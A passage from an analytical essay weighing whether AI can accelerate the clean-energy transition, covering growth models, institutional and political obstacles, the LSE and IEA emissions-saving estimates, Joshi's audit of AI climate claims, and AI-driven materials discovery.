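Xᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, A is the general level of technology, and ρ describes how easily one task can stand in for another. When ρ is negative, plenty of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another, just as extra ovens don't help a bakery that has run out of flour. With two equally important tasks and ρ at −1, doing ten times as much of one raises output by 82%, and doing an unlimited amount of it only doubles output. Amdahl's law is this formula with ρ at −1 and each stage weighted by the time it takes.

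As machines make some tasks cheap, spending shifts to the tasks that are still expensive, a pattern economists call Baumol's cost disease. Growth then depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve", as Aghion and his co-authors put it. They apply this to research as well as production, and show that these hard-to-improve tasks can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates much of the work of producing ideas.

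In the United States, for example, panels make up only about a tenth of what a household pays for home solar. Most of the rest goes on other equipment, labour, permits, marketing and profit. If an AI discovered how to make panels for nothing, the bill would fall by about a tenth.

It is uncertain how quickly AI will take over the weak links. Jones and Tonetti fitted a weak-link model to American history and found that automation speeds up growth remarkably slowly, even once machines do most tasks. In their model, output is only 4% higher by 2040, according to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026). Charles Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the large gains will come only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

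Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts Jones and Tonetti's framework but expects faster growth. Their fastest scenario has the economy growing by 13% a year in 2040, while the post expects at least 30%, because a general-purpose AI should automate the remaining tasks much sooner than past machines would have. The historical data can't settle this, because they come from machines that each did a few things, and there is no reason to expect an AI able to do any job to follow the same curve.

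AI companies' experience fits the weak-link view so far. AI does most of Anthropic's programming, but METR found only a doubling in the pace of improvement, which suggests that much of that pace depends on something other than programming.

### Four slow steps

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply similar reasoning to AI itself. In their 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology and the newsletter of the same name, they separate four steps: inventing a method, turning it into a product, individuals learning to use the product, and organisations and laws changing to suit it. They argue that better AI greatly speeds up the first step but hardly affects the last. Their example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although its drawbacks are well known.

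In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan compares AI to the electrification of factories. At first, owners often replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

For clean energy, the four steps apply twice. A utility or a battery maker first has to learn to use AI well, and then its customers, lenders and regulators have to accept what the AI helped design.

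Narayanan and Kapoor also report that AI often takes over the parts of a job that earlier technology had already made quick, while regulation or other outside constraints keep the slow parts slow. They add that in fields such as law, both sides get the same tools and the resulting arms race cancels out the gains. The same could happen with permits, since developers can use AI to write environmental assessments quickly and opponents can use it to write long objections just as quickly.

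They insist that their argument doesn't depend on AI progress stalling, so this year's mathematical breakthroughs don't count against it. This makes it hard to test, especially since they decline to say what 2035 will look like. But they admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself in an accelerating loop. METR found that AI's own help probably explains most of Anthropic's speed-up, which is at least a step toward such a loop.

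### The size of the thing to replace

Vaclav Smil, a Czech-Canadian historian of energy, puts less weight on institutions than on the energy system's enormous size and how long its parts last. When the shift from wood to fossil fuels began, the world burned about 1.5 billion tonnes of wood a year. In 2022 it produced about 15.5 billion tonnes of coal, oil and gas, Smil (2024) calculates in *Halfway Between Kyoto and 2050*, written for the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank in Canada.

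His list of what must be replaced includes more than 4 terawatts of coal and gas power stations, nearly 1.5 billion combustion engines, over half a billion gas furnaces, almost 120,000 merchant ships and nearly 25,000 jetliners. The world sells about 90 million new cars and trucks a year, so even if all of them were electric from tomorrow, replacing the engines would take more than 16 years.

Past energy transitions suggest that a fast shift to clean energy is unlikely. Coal did not overtake wood until 1900. Oil took nearly a century after the first modern wells to supply a quarter of fossil energy, and natural gas took about 130 years. *A Global Transition to Renewable Energy Will Take Many Decades*, published in Scientific American, says each change from one dominant fuel to the next has typically taken 50 to 60 years. Global fossil fuel use grew by 55% between 1997, the year of the Kyoto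 climate treaty, and 2023.

Smil calls comparisons between energy technology and mobile phones a category mistake, which is also an answer to Amodei's hope that cheap energy technology will spread as phones did. A phone is one kind of device at the user's end, whereas an energy source needs mines, factories, power lines and machines that can use it, all of which have to be built.

Smil probably overstates the case in two ways. He estimates that the world needs about 700 exajoules a year of new clean energy by 2050, far more than the roughly 500 it burned as fossil fuel in 2022. That looks too high even with growing demand, because electric cars and heat pumps need much less energy than the engines and boilers they replace. Also, nobody was trying to hurry the earlier transitions. Britain got about 40% of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal power station in 2024, after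 a carbon price, tighter pollution rules, cheap gas and subsidised wind had made coal unprofitable. Smil allows that small countries can move faster than the world, but Britain's twelve years is still far less than fifty.

Britain's experience fits poorly with Smil's view but supports those who think politics sets the pace. Dotson cites the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme as proof of what committed governments can do, while Smil thinks no commitment could make the transition both rapid and cheap. Dotson's examples aren't very close parallels to the energy transition, because each project had a single customer with a huge budget and no established industry to displace.

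### Who would lose

Someone usually profits from the obstacles to clean energy or has paid for them. *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, a 2021 article by Colgan, Green and Hale, describes climate politics as a contest between owners of assets that cause warming, such as oil fields, cattle farms and car plants, and owners of assets that warming threatens, such as coastal property and fisheries. Each round of climate policy or damage changes what these assets are worth. Because valuable assets bring political power, it also changes who can win the next round.

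Colgan and his co-authors think obstruction explains more about climate politics than free riding does. Most earlier theories treated climate change as a free-riding problem, in which each country hopes that others will pay for emissions cuts. But a free rider would want other countries to cut emissions, while a country that depends on oil exports loses if any country does. Saudi Arabia, for example, worked hard to undermine the UN climate panel's 2018 report on 1.5°C.

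A policy that would benefit the country overall can fail when its costs fall on a few companies and its benefits are spread thinly across many people. Suppose a rule would cost one coal company $1 billion and save 50 million households $40 each, or $2 billion in total. The company has good reason to spend tens of millions on lawyers and lobbyists, but hardly any household will spend an afternoon lobbying to save $40. According to a 2019 count, the five largest private oil companies were spending more than $200 million a year on climate lobbying, which is little compared with the trillions of dollars in value that fossil fuel assets could lose under strict climate policy.

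More than money is at stake. Three political scientists use the term "existential politics" for disputes in which one side could entirely lose something central to its life. When their article came out, the power plants at Bełchatów, a Polish mining town, generated a fifth of Poland's electricity, and the company that runs them employed 8,000 people in a town of 60,000. The town honours the miners' patron saint, and its logo is an "on" button. A better battery would make such a town's position worse, and its voters know this.

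Green thinks governments have spent three decades measuring and trading tonnes of carbon when they should have been changing who holds power. Champatsingh (2025), in *Existential Politics*, summarises her argument that owners of green assets are still fewer and weaker than owners of fossil assets. Green wants governments to use tax, finance and trade rules to create more owners of green assets.

Noah Gordon, in Jacobin, goes further and wants AI itself under public control. He concedes that AI could help make astonishing breakthroughs well before 2050, but doubts they would change political relations quickly enough. He compares Huang's vague promises to the 2013 climate model of the economist William Nordhaus, Ted Nordhaus's uncle, which simply assumed a future "backstop technology" that could replace all fossil fuels.

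Gordon's best example is carbon removal, which grows a thousandfold over two or three decades in many climate scenarios. That means growth of 26% to 41% a year in a business with almost no natural customers. Removal would rise from 0.002 GtCO2 in 2025 to about 2 GtCO2 a year, or 5% of today's fossil emissions. AI could make the machines cheaper, but somebody would still have to pay to run them.

His remedy is less convincing than his diagnosis. Governments already own most of the world's oil reserves and many of its coal plants, and public ownership hasn't made them more willing to leave the oil in the ground or close the plants.

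### When cheaper technology changes the politics

Optimists can use the theory of Colgan and his co-authors to support their own case. If power follows the value of assets, cheap clean technology weakens the owners of fossil assets by making those assets worth less. It also creates new owners, such as battery makers, solar installers and households with rooftop panels, who will defend the policies that help them.

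Something like this happened with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, another of Dotson's examples of political commitment. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted controls for years but supported international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell substitutes. Historians disagree about how much the substitutes mattered, but the politics became easier once the industry had something else to sell.

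There are two problems with relying on this. Owners of threatened assets usually fight harder before they become weaker. When solar panels became cheap, American electric utilities lobbied to reduce what homeowners could earn by selling power back to the grid. AI could also make oil and gas cheaper to produce, which would raise the value of the assets whose owners are obstructing clean energy.

AI might also shorten the later stages, contrary to the third premise. The IEA describes a laboratory in California where robots make energy-storage materials and can process up to 100 times as many samples a day as people can. The agency also hopes engineers can use "digital twins", detailed computer models of a plant, to find mistakes before construction begins. Mitra Chem, an American battery-materials company, raised $80 million on the promise of cutting the time from laboratory to production by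 more than 90%.

If every technology got the speedup Mitra Chem promised, the 20 years in the earlier example would become 11, as in the table's third row. Ten of those 11 years would go to building factories and finding customers. AI can plan a factory and probably help to build it faster, but it cannot make a bank lend, a steelmaker scrap a working furnace or a county approve a power line. The people making those decisions may have good reasons to take their time.

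### Where invention is still missing

The sceptics' case is weakest in sectors that still lack a cheap clean option. Smil himself notes that no zero-carbon process makes essential materials such as iron, cement and plastics at large commercial scale.

Steelmaking accounts for roughly 7% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. Blast furnaces make about 70% of steel, and they use coal as an ingredient as well as a fuel, because the carbon pulls the oxygen out of iron ore. Hydrogen can do the same job, leaving water instead of carbon dioxide, but clean hydrogen is expensive. An AI that found a better catalyst for making hydrogen, or a cheap way to reduce iron directly with electricity, would solve a problem that permit reform can't solve.

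Cement has a similar problem. Its main ingredient, lime, is made by heating limestone, which gives off about 0.79 tonnes of carbon dioxide for every tonne of lime as it breaks down. Running the kiln entirely on solar power would therefore remove less than half of cement's emissions. But Gates counts several companies whose clean cement already competes on cost. If he is right, cement now supports the sceptics' case rather than the optimists', because the remaining task is to get builders, standards bodies and existing cement companies to accept the clean version.

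Weight is the main obstacle to electric flight. A kilogram of jet fuel holds about 12 kilowatt-hours of energy, about forty times as much as a kilogram of good battery cells. Electric motors waste less energy than jet engines, which narrows the gap to about twentyfold. Better batteries could make short electric flights practical, but long flights will probably need a clean liquid fuel, which still costs more than twice as much as ordinary jet fuel.

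Long-duration storage, which would carry a grid through a week or two without much wind or sun, is expensive because it sits idle most of the time. If a battery costs $100 per kilowatt-hour of capacity and lasts 15 years, filling and emptying it 300 times a year adds about 2 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour it delivers. Using it only three times a year raises that to over $2. Lithium-ion batteries would have to become around a hundred times cheaper to match the 2-cent figure when used that rarely. That calls for a different kind of storage, probably made of something as cheap as iron, salt or hot rock, and AI might be very good at searching for it.

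Even in these sectors, when a clean process is invented matters less than when owners next have to decide whether to reinvest in their equipment. A blast furnace needs a new lining every 15 to 20 years, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. An owner who pays for one in 2030 will want to use it until at least 2045. If the cheap clean process arrives in 2042, as in the illustrative sum, the owner will already have paid for the furnace, so the new process will have to cost less than the coal and ore alone.

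## The case that AI can cut emissions if governments steer it

Optimists expect cheap technology to overcome political obstacles, while sceptics expect politics to hold it back. A third group, mostly economists and energy analysts, thinks the outcome depends on what governments do with AI. They estimate that AI could cut emissions by one to five billion tonnes a year by 2035, more than its own electricity use would add, but they doubt that markets alone would deliver these cuts.

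Nicholas Stern led the British government's 2006 review of the economics of climate change and chairs the Grantham Research Institute, a climate research centre at the London School of Economics (LSE). He said in a release from the institute that, without public policy, companies may have weaker reasons to apply AI to socially useful work than to use it to influence demand. An AI company can charge a retailer for better advertising, but it can't charge anyone for preventing a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions unless a carbon price or a regulation gives that tonne a value.

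### Savings in power, food and cars

Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, estimated how much AI could cut emissions from electricity, meat and dairy, and cars and vans. Together these sectors emit about 27 GtCO2e a year, nearly half of the world's total. (GtCO2e counts methane and other greenhouse gases at their equivalent in carbon dioxide.) For each sector, the team compared emissions in 2035 with and without extra help from AI. The case without it assumes that governments meet the climate pledges they have announced.

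AI can help a low-carbon product in two ways in this analysis: more people use it, or each unit of it does more. To estimate the first, the team assumed that products spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up. Three conditions determine how far along the curve a product has got: whether people can afford it, whether they like it and whether they can easily get it. The researchers rated each condition on a five-step scale from dark red (−2) to dark green (+2) and combined the ratings:

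maturity score = w₁ × affordability + w₂ × attractiveness + w₃ × accessibility

The weights w differ by sector. In electricity, for instance, price has the largest weight because investors in power stations care most about cost. Each score corresponds to a market share on the sector's S-curve.

Suppose the weights for a meat substitute are 0.5 for price, 0.3 for taste and 0.2 for availability. It costs more than meat (−1), tastes acceptable (0) and is easy to find (+1), so it scores −0.3. If AI finds proteins that make it cheaper and tastier than meat (+1 for both), the score rises to 1.0 and the model assigns it a larger share of the market. The weights and ratings are invented, but the team used this procedure.

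The results by sector:

| Sector | Emissions in 2023 (GtCO2e) | AI's saving in 2035 (GtCO2e) | Where the saving comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 15.3 | 1.8 | More output from each solar panel and wind turbine |
| Meat and dairy | 8.7 | 0.9 to 3.0 | More people eating substitutes |
| Cars and vans | 3.2 | 0.5 to 0.6 | Mostly shared cars driving fewer kilometres, plus more electric cars |
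| Total | 27.2 | 3.2 to 5.4 | |

In electricity, AI has almost no effect on how fast solar and wind spread, because they already score so well on price and appeal. Sceptics would say the same. The 1.8 GtCO2e reduction comes from better forecasts and better management of batteries and electric cars, which the team assumes could raise the load factor of solar and wind (the share of its maximum possible output that a plant delivers over a year) by up to 20%.

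A 20% gain in usable solar and wind power is a lot to expect from software, which can mainly reduce curtailment, the output that operators throw away when the grid has no use for it. To gain 20% that way, a grid would have to be wasting a sixth of its solar and wind power, and most large grids waste much less than that today. Curtailment will probably grow as solar and wind do, so the figure could look more reasonable by 2035.

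Meat and dairy account for nearly all of the range. Without them, the total would be 2.3 to 2.4 GtCO2e. The upper end requires AI to make substitutes as cheap as meat and dairy in every product category, so that they take 27% to 50% of the market by 2035, compared with 8% to 14% otherwise. Even 8% to 14% looks optimistic, because plant-based meat now has only around 1% of American retail meat sales, and its sales have fallen since 2021.

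The study's main weakness is that the researchers assumed AI's effect on price and taste and then calculated the effect on emissions, without testing whether AI can make a convincing cheese. Outsiders can't easily check the ratings either, because the underlying data are confidential and held by Systemiq, the consultancy that co-wrote the study.

Stern and colleagues compare these savings with the emissions from the electricity that data centres and AI would use in 2035 for all purposes, not just climate work, which they estimate at 0.4 to 1.6 GtCO2e a year. They multiplied three projections of electricity use by the average carbon intensity of the world's grids under three IEA scenarios. They gave data centres no credit for buying renewable power, which makes the estimate higher, and left out emissions from making chips and buildings, which makes it lower. Subtracting the highest estimate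 of emissions (1.6 GtCO2e) from the lowest estimate of savings (3.2 GtCO2e) still leaves a net saving of 1.6 GtCO2e a year.

### What existing tools could save

In *Energy and AI*, a report led by Spencer and Singh (2025), the IEA asked the more modest question of how far emissions would fall if companies everywhere adopted AI tools that some already use. Its Widespread Adoption Case covers industry, transport and buildings, and excludes any breakthroughs AI might make in the next ten years.

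Better routes and smoother driving make vehicles 5% to 10% more efficient, and smarter control of heating and air conditioning saves a building around 10% of its energy. Light industry, such as electronics and machinery, could save 8% by 2035, according to the IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*. The agency's analysts wrote in RiEnergia, an Italian energy publication, that savings in industry would exceed Mexico's present energy use, and that savings in transport would match the energy used by 120 million cars.

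Together the savings come to 1.4 GtCO2 in 2035, according to the IEA's *AI and climate change*. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) reported that this is around 5% of energy-related emissions that year. It is also about four times the emissions of all data centres in the IEA's main projection, and would still be three times their emissions if data centres grew much faster than expected.

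The IEA's 1.4 GtCO2 is an estimate of how much the tools could cut emissions if almost everybody used them. The agency doesn't predict such wide adoption. It says there is "currently no momentum" that could ensure it, and that without the right conditions AI's combined effect could be marginal even in 2035.

In a 2026 follow-up, the IEA estimated that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption, if companies overcome the barriers to using them. Burning 13 exajoules of natural gas releases about 0.7 GtCO2, and getting the same energy from coal releases about 1.2 GtCO2. Saving electricity could avoid more CO2 per exajoule in countries that generate it from coal. The new estimate therefore implies emissions cuts in roughly the same range as the old one, perhaps a little lower.

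### Why the two totals differ

Stern's team finds savings two to four times as large as the IEA's, but the two mostly measured different things.

| | Stern and colleagues | IEA |
|---|---|---|
| Saving in 2035 | 3.2 to 5.4 GtCO2e | 1.4 GtCO2 |
| Gases | All greenhouse gases, including methane from cattle | Carbon dioxide |
| Sectors | Electricity, meat and dairy, cars and vans | Industry, transport, buildings |
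| Starting point | Governments keep their announced pledges | Present policies |
| What AI does | Makes clean products cheaper and better, and runs them more efficiently | Spreads tools that already exist |
| Emissions from computing | 0.4 to 1.6 GtCO2e | About 0.35 to 0.5 GtCO2 |

Only cars and vans clearly appear in both estimates. The gap between them comes from food, the assumed gains in solar and wind, and how much each team was willing to assume about AI. The different starting points don't explain it. The LSE team assumed that governments keep their pledges, which leaves fewer emissions for AI to remove and should have made its figure smaller than the IEA's.

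If the savings in each estimate built up evenly over the nine years to 2035, the IEA's would take about 0.4 percentage points off the yearly growth in fossil emissions, which has recently been 0.8%. Those in the larger estimate would take roughly 0.6 to 1.1 points off the yearly growth in all greenhouse gas emissions. So the tools the IEA counts might halve the growth in emissions, and the broader set of uses might stop it. But neither would put emissions on course to halve within two decades.

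Both estimates leave out large effects that could raise or lower the savings. Stern and colleagues explicitly exclude rebound effects and any use of AI in polluting industries, such as finding more oil. The IEA warns that rebound could cancel the savings, for example if self-driving cars draw people away from trains and buses, but it doesn't subtract any rebound from its total. Neither estimate counts emissions from faster economic growth. In its follow-up, the IEA estimates that faster growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, which could cancel the whole 3% saving. In some economic models, AI raises emissions overall.

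However, neither estimate includes the transformed research system that optimists expect. The LSE model allows for better batteries and proteins, but a century of progress in a decade is far outside its scope.

A less obvious omission is how much of the saving would happen without AI. A building manager can cut heating bills with a timer and a competent engineer, so the 10% saving can be credited to AI only if the manager would not have taken those steps anyway.

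### Why energy companies are slow to use AI

Many of these tools should pay for themselves. The IEA thinks AI could cut energy costs by 3 to 10 percentage points in industries such as steel and chemicals, where energy is a large expense and profit margins are thin.

In the agency's survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier to using more AI. Fragmented data and worries about privacy and cyberattacks also limit their use of AI. Policies that require open electricity data cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption, and policies that promote AI in the energy sector cover less than half of energy demand. Much of the sector's equipment is also too old or too simple to send data to a computer or take instructions from one.

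Public policy can do more about some of these barriers than others. A regulator can, at fairly low cost, order grid companies to publish data in a common format. Skills take longer to build, and a utility that trains a good data scientist may lose her to a technology company. Slow reinvestment cycles hold back the replacement of old equipment, as they do clean technology generally.

Optimists reasonably reply that if the main shortage is of people who can write and maintain software, AI that writes software addresses it directly. Coding tools in 2026 are far better than those available when the IEA published its first estimate, and a small utility might soon get by with one engineer where it needed ten. But a coding agent can't read data that a grid company refuses to release, or control a boiler that has no sensors. It might also increase worry about cyberattacks, since the same tools help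 attackers.

### Steering what researchers work on

Governments can also influence what people invent. Older models of climate economics, such as William Nordhaus's, ignored this and assumed that technology improved at a pace no one could influence. Hémous (2024) told his audience in *Green Innovation* that in such models, the most important policy question is often how to get the carbon price right.

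In 2012 Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous published a model in which researchers choose between clean and dirty technology according to which pays better. Economists call this approach directed technical change. An inventor earns more by improving the technology that already works better, because it has the larger market. In simplified form:

reward for clean research ÷ reward for dirty research ≈ (clean productivity ÷ dirty productivity)^k

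Here k = (1 − α)(ε − 1). The term ε measures how easily buyers can switch between clean and dirty energy, and α is the weight of machines, as opposed to labour, in production. If ε is 3 and α is a third, k is 4/3. Suppose clean technology is half as productive as dirty. Then clean research earns 0.5^(4/3), or about 40% of what dirty research earns. Most inventors therefore work on dirty technology, which improves further, and next year the gap is wider. (This leaves out a smaller term for how many researchers already work on each side, and assumes that both have the same chance of success.)

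A research subsidy or a carbon price can break the pattern by making clean research more profitable. Once clean technology has caught up, the same pattern favours it and the government can withdraw its help. Delay makes catching up harder, because dirty technology keeps improving while governments wait.

Evidence suggests that inventors behave somewhat like this. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2023) report in *Green innovation and the transition toward a clean economy* that firms' past research influences whether they later choose green or dirty innovation. In *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, Dugoua and Gerarden (2023) use changes in natural gas prices to study how individual inventors respond to financial incentives. They estimate that a price rise equal to the social cost of carbon (the damage the emissions do) would increase clean electricity patents by about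 a third.

Most of that increase would come from existing clean-technology inventors filing more patents. Relatively few new inventors would join them, so Dugoua and Gerarden suggest policies to train more. If they are right, the supply of inventors limits how much a carbon price can achieve, and AI that can do some of their work would make the price more effective.

### Does AI favour clean technology?

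AI helps oil engineers as well as battery chemists, and the results of a model like this depend a good deal on which it helps more. Three LSE researchers, Andres, Dugoua and Dumas (2022), tried to find out in *Directed technological change and general purpose technologies*. They added AI to the 2012 model as a stock of knowledge that makes each invention more valuable, by an amount that depends on how well the sector can absorb that knowledge.

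In theory, AI affects the direction of research in two ways. It weakens the influence of past innovation, because it gives the less mature technology a chance to catch up. It also widens the range of situations in which research turns clean if clean technology absorbs AI better than dirty technology does, and narrows that range if dirty technology absorbs it better.

The size of the effect depends on how close the rewards for clean and dirty research already are. Take the earlier example, in which clean research earns 40% as much as dirty. Suppose a successful invention normally improves a technology by 10%, and AI raises this to 20% for clean inventions and 15% for dirty ones. The ratio of clean to dirty rewards rises by a factor of 1.20 ÷ 1.15, to about 42%, and almost no researchers change field. If the rewards were nearly equal to begin with, the same change could make clean research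 the more rewarding choice. Batteries and solar panels have got that close, but clean jet fuel hasn't.

To measure the absorption of AI, Andres and colleagues examined patents from around the world for about 2.5 million inventions in electricity and transport from 1990 to 2018. They calculated the share of each invention's citations that went to AI patents, since patents cite the earlier patents they build on. That share averaged only 0.3%, but clean inventions cited AI about four times as often as dirty ones.

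The gap between clean and dirty inventions shrinks in narrower comparisons. Among inventions from the same firm, clean ones cited AI about three times as often as dirty ones. Among more valuable inventions, those with patents in the United States, Europe and Japan, clean ones cited it about twice as often. Nearly all of the gap comes from transport. In electricity, clean and dirty patents didn't differ reliably once the researchers controlled for quality. Companies with long experience in energy also applied AI less, which suggests that newer entrants may be quicker to use it.

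Patent data are a rough guide here. For example, the study lists a "robotic cleaning device" as a clean transport invention that cites AI heavily. The data also end in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, so they don't cover the general-purpose systems of 2026.

Citations can't show whether AI caused firms to do more clean research, because a company enthusiastic about new technology might pursue both. In a newer version of the study, the LSE team therefore used a shift-share instrument, according to the Grantham Research Institute's *Directed Technological Change and General Purpose Technologies* (2025). They looked at where each energy firm's inventors already worked and how fast AI research grew in those places.

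Suppose 60% of a turbine maker's inventors work near Munich and 40% near Osaka. If AI research then grows by 50% around Munich and 10% around Osaka, the firm's exposure to AI rises by 34%. The firm chose those locations before the growth, so its exposure comes largely from luck.

LSE's *How AI can Lower the Cost of the Net-Zero transition*, a briefing on the study, reports that energy firms near AI innovators used AI more and, as a result, moved research effort from dirty to clean technology. This is the best evidence so far that AI shifts energy research toward clean technology without anyone directing it, but it is not conclusive. Places where AI research boomed, such as California, also had strict climate rules, generous investors and large universities, any of which could have pushed firms toward clean technology. The method works only to the extent that the researchers can separate these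 influences from the effect of AI.

When the team put the tilt into a model of the whole economy, the carbon tax needed to meet a given emissions target fell because clean technology caught up sooner. But subsidizing AI research alone drew researchers out of clean energy and into AI, which made the transition more expensive. The team recommends raising support for both fields together and encouraging AI and energy researchers to work in the same places.

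That warning applies to a government that pays for chips and data centres and counts them as climate policy. Private investment has also shifted towards AI since the study began. According to the IEA, five technology companies now invest more than the world spends on producing oil and gas. If AI attracts people who would otherwise have designed batteries, governments may have to spend more on clean research just to keep it at its previous level.

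### Joshi's audit

All these estimates depend on claims about what AI does in particular factories, grids and vehicles. In *The AI Climate Hoax*, the Australian energy analyst Ketan Joshi (2026) examined the evidence cited for 154 claims that AI reduces emissions. The claims came from eight prominent documents, including two chapters of *Energy and AI*, the LSE team's paper, and reports and web pages by Microsoft and Google. For each claim, Joshi recorded the type of AI involved and the strongest evidence cited.

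Only 26% of the claims cited published academic research, while 36% cited nothing. Another 29% relied on corporate websites and reports, and 8% on news stories, institutions, campaign groups or unpublished papers. Some of the sources were weak. The IEA's source for a 5% fuel saving across the fleet of Carnival, the cruise operator, was a website with no named authors. Google had repeated for years that AI could cut global emissions by 5% to 10% by 2030. Joshi traced this figure to a 2021 blog post by the Boston Consulting Group, which had extrapolated it from experience with clients.

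Google reported that its solar mapping tool helped partners avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions in 2024. The figure is accurate but can mislead, because it counts the savings from all the rooftop panels whose installation the tool assisted, including many that households would have installed without it.

Joshi also classed 150 of the 154 claims as being about "traditional" AI, such as forecasting models, image recognition and systems trained for one narrow job. Only four, all from a 2023 Microsoft document, involved general chatbots like ChatGPT. But he cites projections from the equipment maker Schneider Electric in which generative AI, which produces text, images and video, uses six to fourteen times as much energy as traditional AI in 2030. He argues that companies are using the benefits of traditional AI to excuse the pollution from generative AI.

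The audit deserves some scepticism too. Joshi graded the citations rather than the claims themselves. A factory's measured saving may be real even if no journal article describes it, and a published article may describe a simulation that no factory ever tried. Half of the documents came from Microsoft or its staff, and a different selection might have produced different percentages. Joshi concludes that the case for a net benefit "lacks any credible basis", but he didn't examine the models behind the billion-tonne totals. He also misdescribes one of them, reporting that Stern's team claimed a 36% cut in global emissions, when they had written that AI could move the three sectors 36% closer to an ambitious path.

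Campaigners have stretched the findings further. Stand.earth's *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* calls 74% of the claims "unproven". That figure includes every claim without a published academic citation, so it treats claims that cite a government report the same as claims that cite nothing.

Defenders of the estimates can point to a growing number of measured cases. *Real-World Impact of AI in Energy*, a casebook that India's Ministry of Power prepared with the IEA in 2026, concentrates on systems already in use, and the IEA also keeps an online collection. These are better evidence than corporate marketing, but the IEA gathered its cases from energy and technology companies, which have little reason to report their failures.

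They can also answer that not all of the savings have to materialise. A quarter of the IEA's 1.4 GtCO2 would match the roughly 0.35 GtCO2 that the agency expects data centres to emit in 2035. For the LSE estimates, the break-even share ranges from 7% in the best case to half in the worst.

The line between traditional and generative AI is also blurry. Joshi counted a generative model trained on a narrow set of chemical structures as traditional, and one built for general use as generative. General systems have since produced new mathematics and algorithms, and they may be the best remedy for the shortage of digital skills that energy companies report. Joshi's sources all date from 2025 or earlier, so they could hardly have covered these developments. Still, he found no verified case of a general chatbot cutting emissions substantially, and a mathematical result such as a proof about fluid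 flow doesn't count as one.

Most of these replies don't refute his argument about excuses. Adding up everything called AI is a reasonable way to judge whether the technology as a whole raises or lowers emissions, but a poor way to decide whether to approve a gas-fired data centre for chatbots, because refusing the data centre wouldn't stop a wind forecast running on a few servers elsewhere. A government that wanted the emissions savings could support the forecast and charge the data centre for its carbon, and neither estimate suggests that it would have to choose between them.

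## Does AI speed up the discovery of energy materials?

The research breakthroughs that optimists hope for depend on how well AI can predict which materials will work. Chemists have now checked enough predictions to judge how good they are. The most famous early claims held up poorly, but the methods have improved, and a few recent results have been used in working laboratory devices.

### How a computer finds a crystal

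Battery electrodes, solar absorbers and magnets are mostly crystals, solids in which the atoms repeat in a regular pattern. A computer search for a new crystal starts with physics. Density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of solving the quantum equations for electrons, gives a crystal's energy from the positions of its atoms. Chemists use that energy to judge whether the crystal would break down into something else:

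stability margin = lowest energy of any mix of other compounds with the same atoms − energy of the crystal

A crystal with a positive margin should not decompose on its own. Chemists measure the margin in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom. For comparison, barium oxide and titanium dioxide release 262 meV per atom when they combine into barium titanate, a common ceramic in electronics. Newly predicted compounds often have margins below 30 meV per atom.

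A DFT calculation can take hours, so researchers train a neural network on hundreds of thousands of finished ones. The network estimates the energy of a new crystal in a fraction of a second. Similar networks estimate other properties, such as the band gap, which determines how much sunlight a solar material can absorb.

Researchers used to generate most candidate materials by swapping elements in known crystals, such as replacing thorium with zirconium. Many now use generative models, which start from a random arrangement of atoms and adjust it step by step towards the patterns in their training data, much as image generators do with pixels. They then run density functional theory (DFT) calculations on the most promising candidates, add the results to the training data and repeat. Some pass the final list to a self-driving laboratory, where robots make and measure samples and an algorithm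 picks the next experiment.

The DFT check matters because stable crystals are rare. Suppose one candidate in a thousand is stable and the network is wrong 1% of the time. Out of a million candidates, it passes about 990 stable ones and about 10,000 unstable ones, so only about 9% of those it passes are stable. DFT can then remove most of the unstable ones with about 11,000 calculations instead of a million.

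### What the calculations leave out

The databases describe perfect crystals at absolute zero, but chemists make crystals in furnaces. At high temperatures, similar elements tend to swap places at random, and the energy advantage of this disorder grows with temperature. When two elements share a position in equal parts, the advantage per shared position is

k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1,000°C this comes to about 76 meV.

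*Materials research with a general-purpose agent* (Pires, Cavignac and colleagues, 2026) describes a compound of strontium, tin and sulphur that looks like a good solar absorber in calculations. But making it from strontium sulphide and tin sulphide releases only 6 meV per atom. Half of its atoms are metals that could mix, and at 1,000°C that disorder would lower the free energy by about 38 meV per atom. A furnace would therefore most likely produce a random alloy instead of the predicted crystal.

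DFT calculations also contain errors. According to Pires and colleagues, the typical error is tens of meV per atom, about as large as most compounds' stability margin. So a compound can look stable in one database and unstable in another.

A correct prediction of a new material doesn't include a way to make it. Pires and colleagues calculated 17.4 billion possible reactions between pairs of stable compounds and compared the results with recipes from published papers. Ranking the reactions by energy released did worse than chance at picking the ingredients chemists had used, because the most energetic reactions involve reactive metals and peroxides that nobody handles in open air. Ranking them by fewest ingredients, then by gentlest reaction, worked better and put the chemists' recipe first in 44% of 1,510 cases.

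A calculation on a perfect crystal also does not show how well a material will last in a device. A solar panel has to survive decades of heat and damp, and a battery electrode has to withstand thousands of cycles in contact with the liquid electrolyte. The IEA notes that people still have to check how a candidate performs at different temperatures and how it reacts with other parts of the device.

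### DeepMind's 2.2 million crystals

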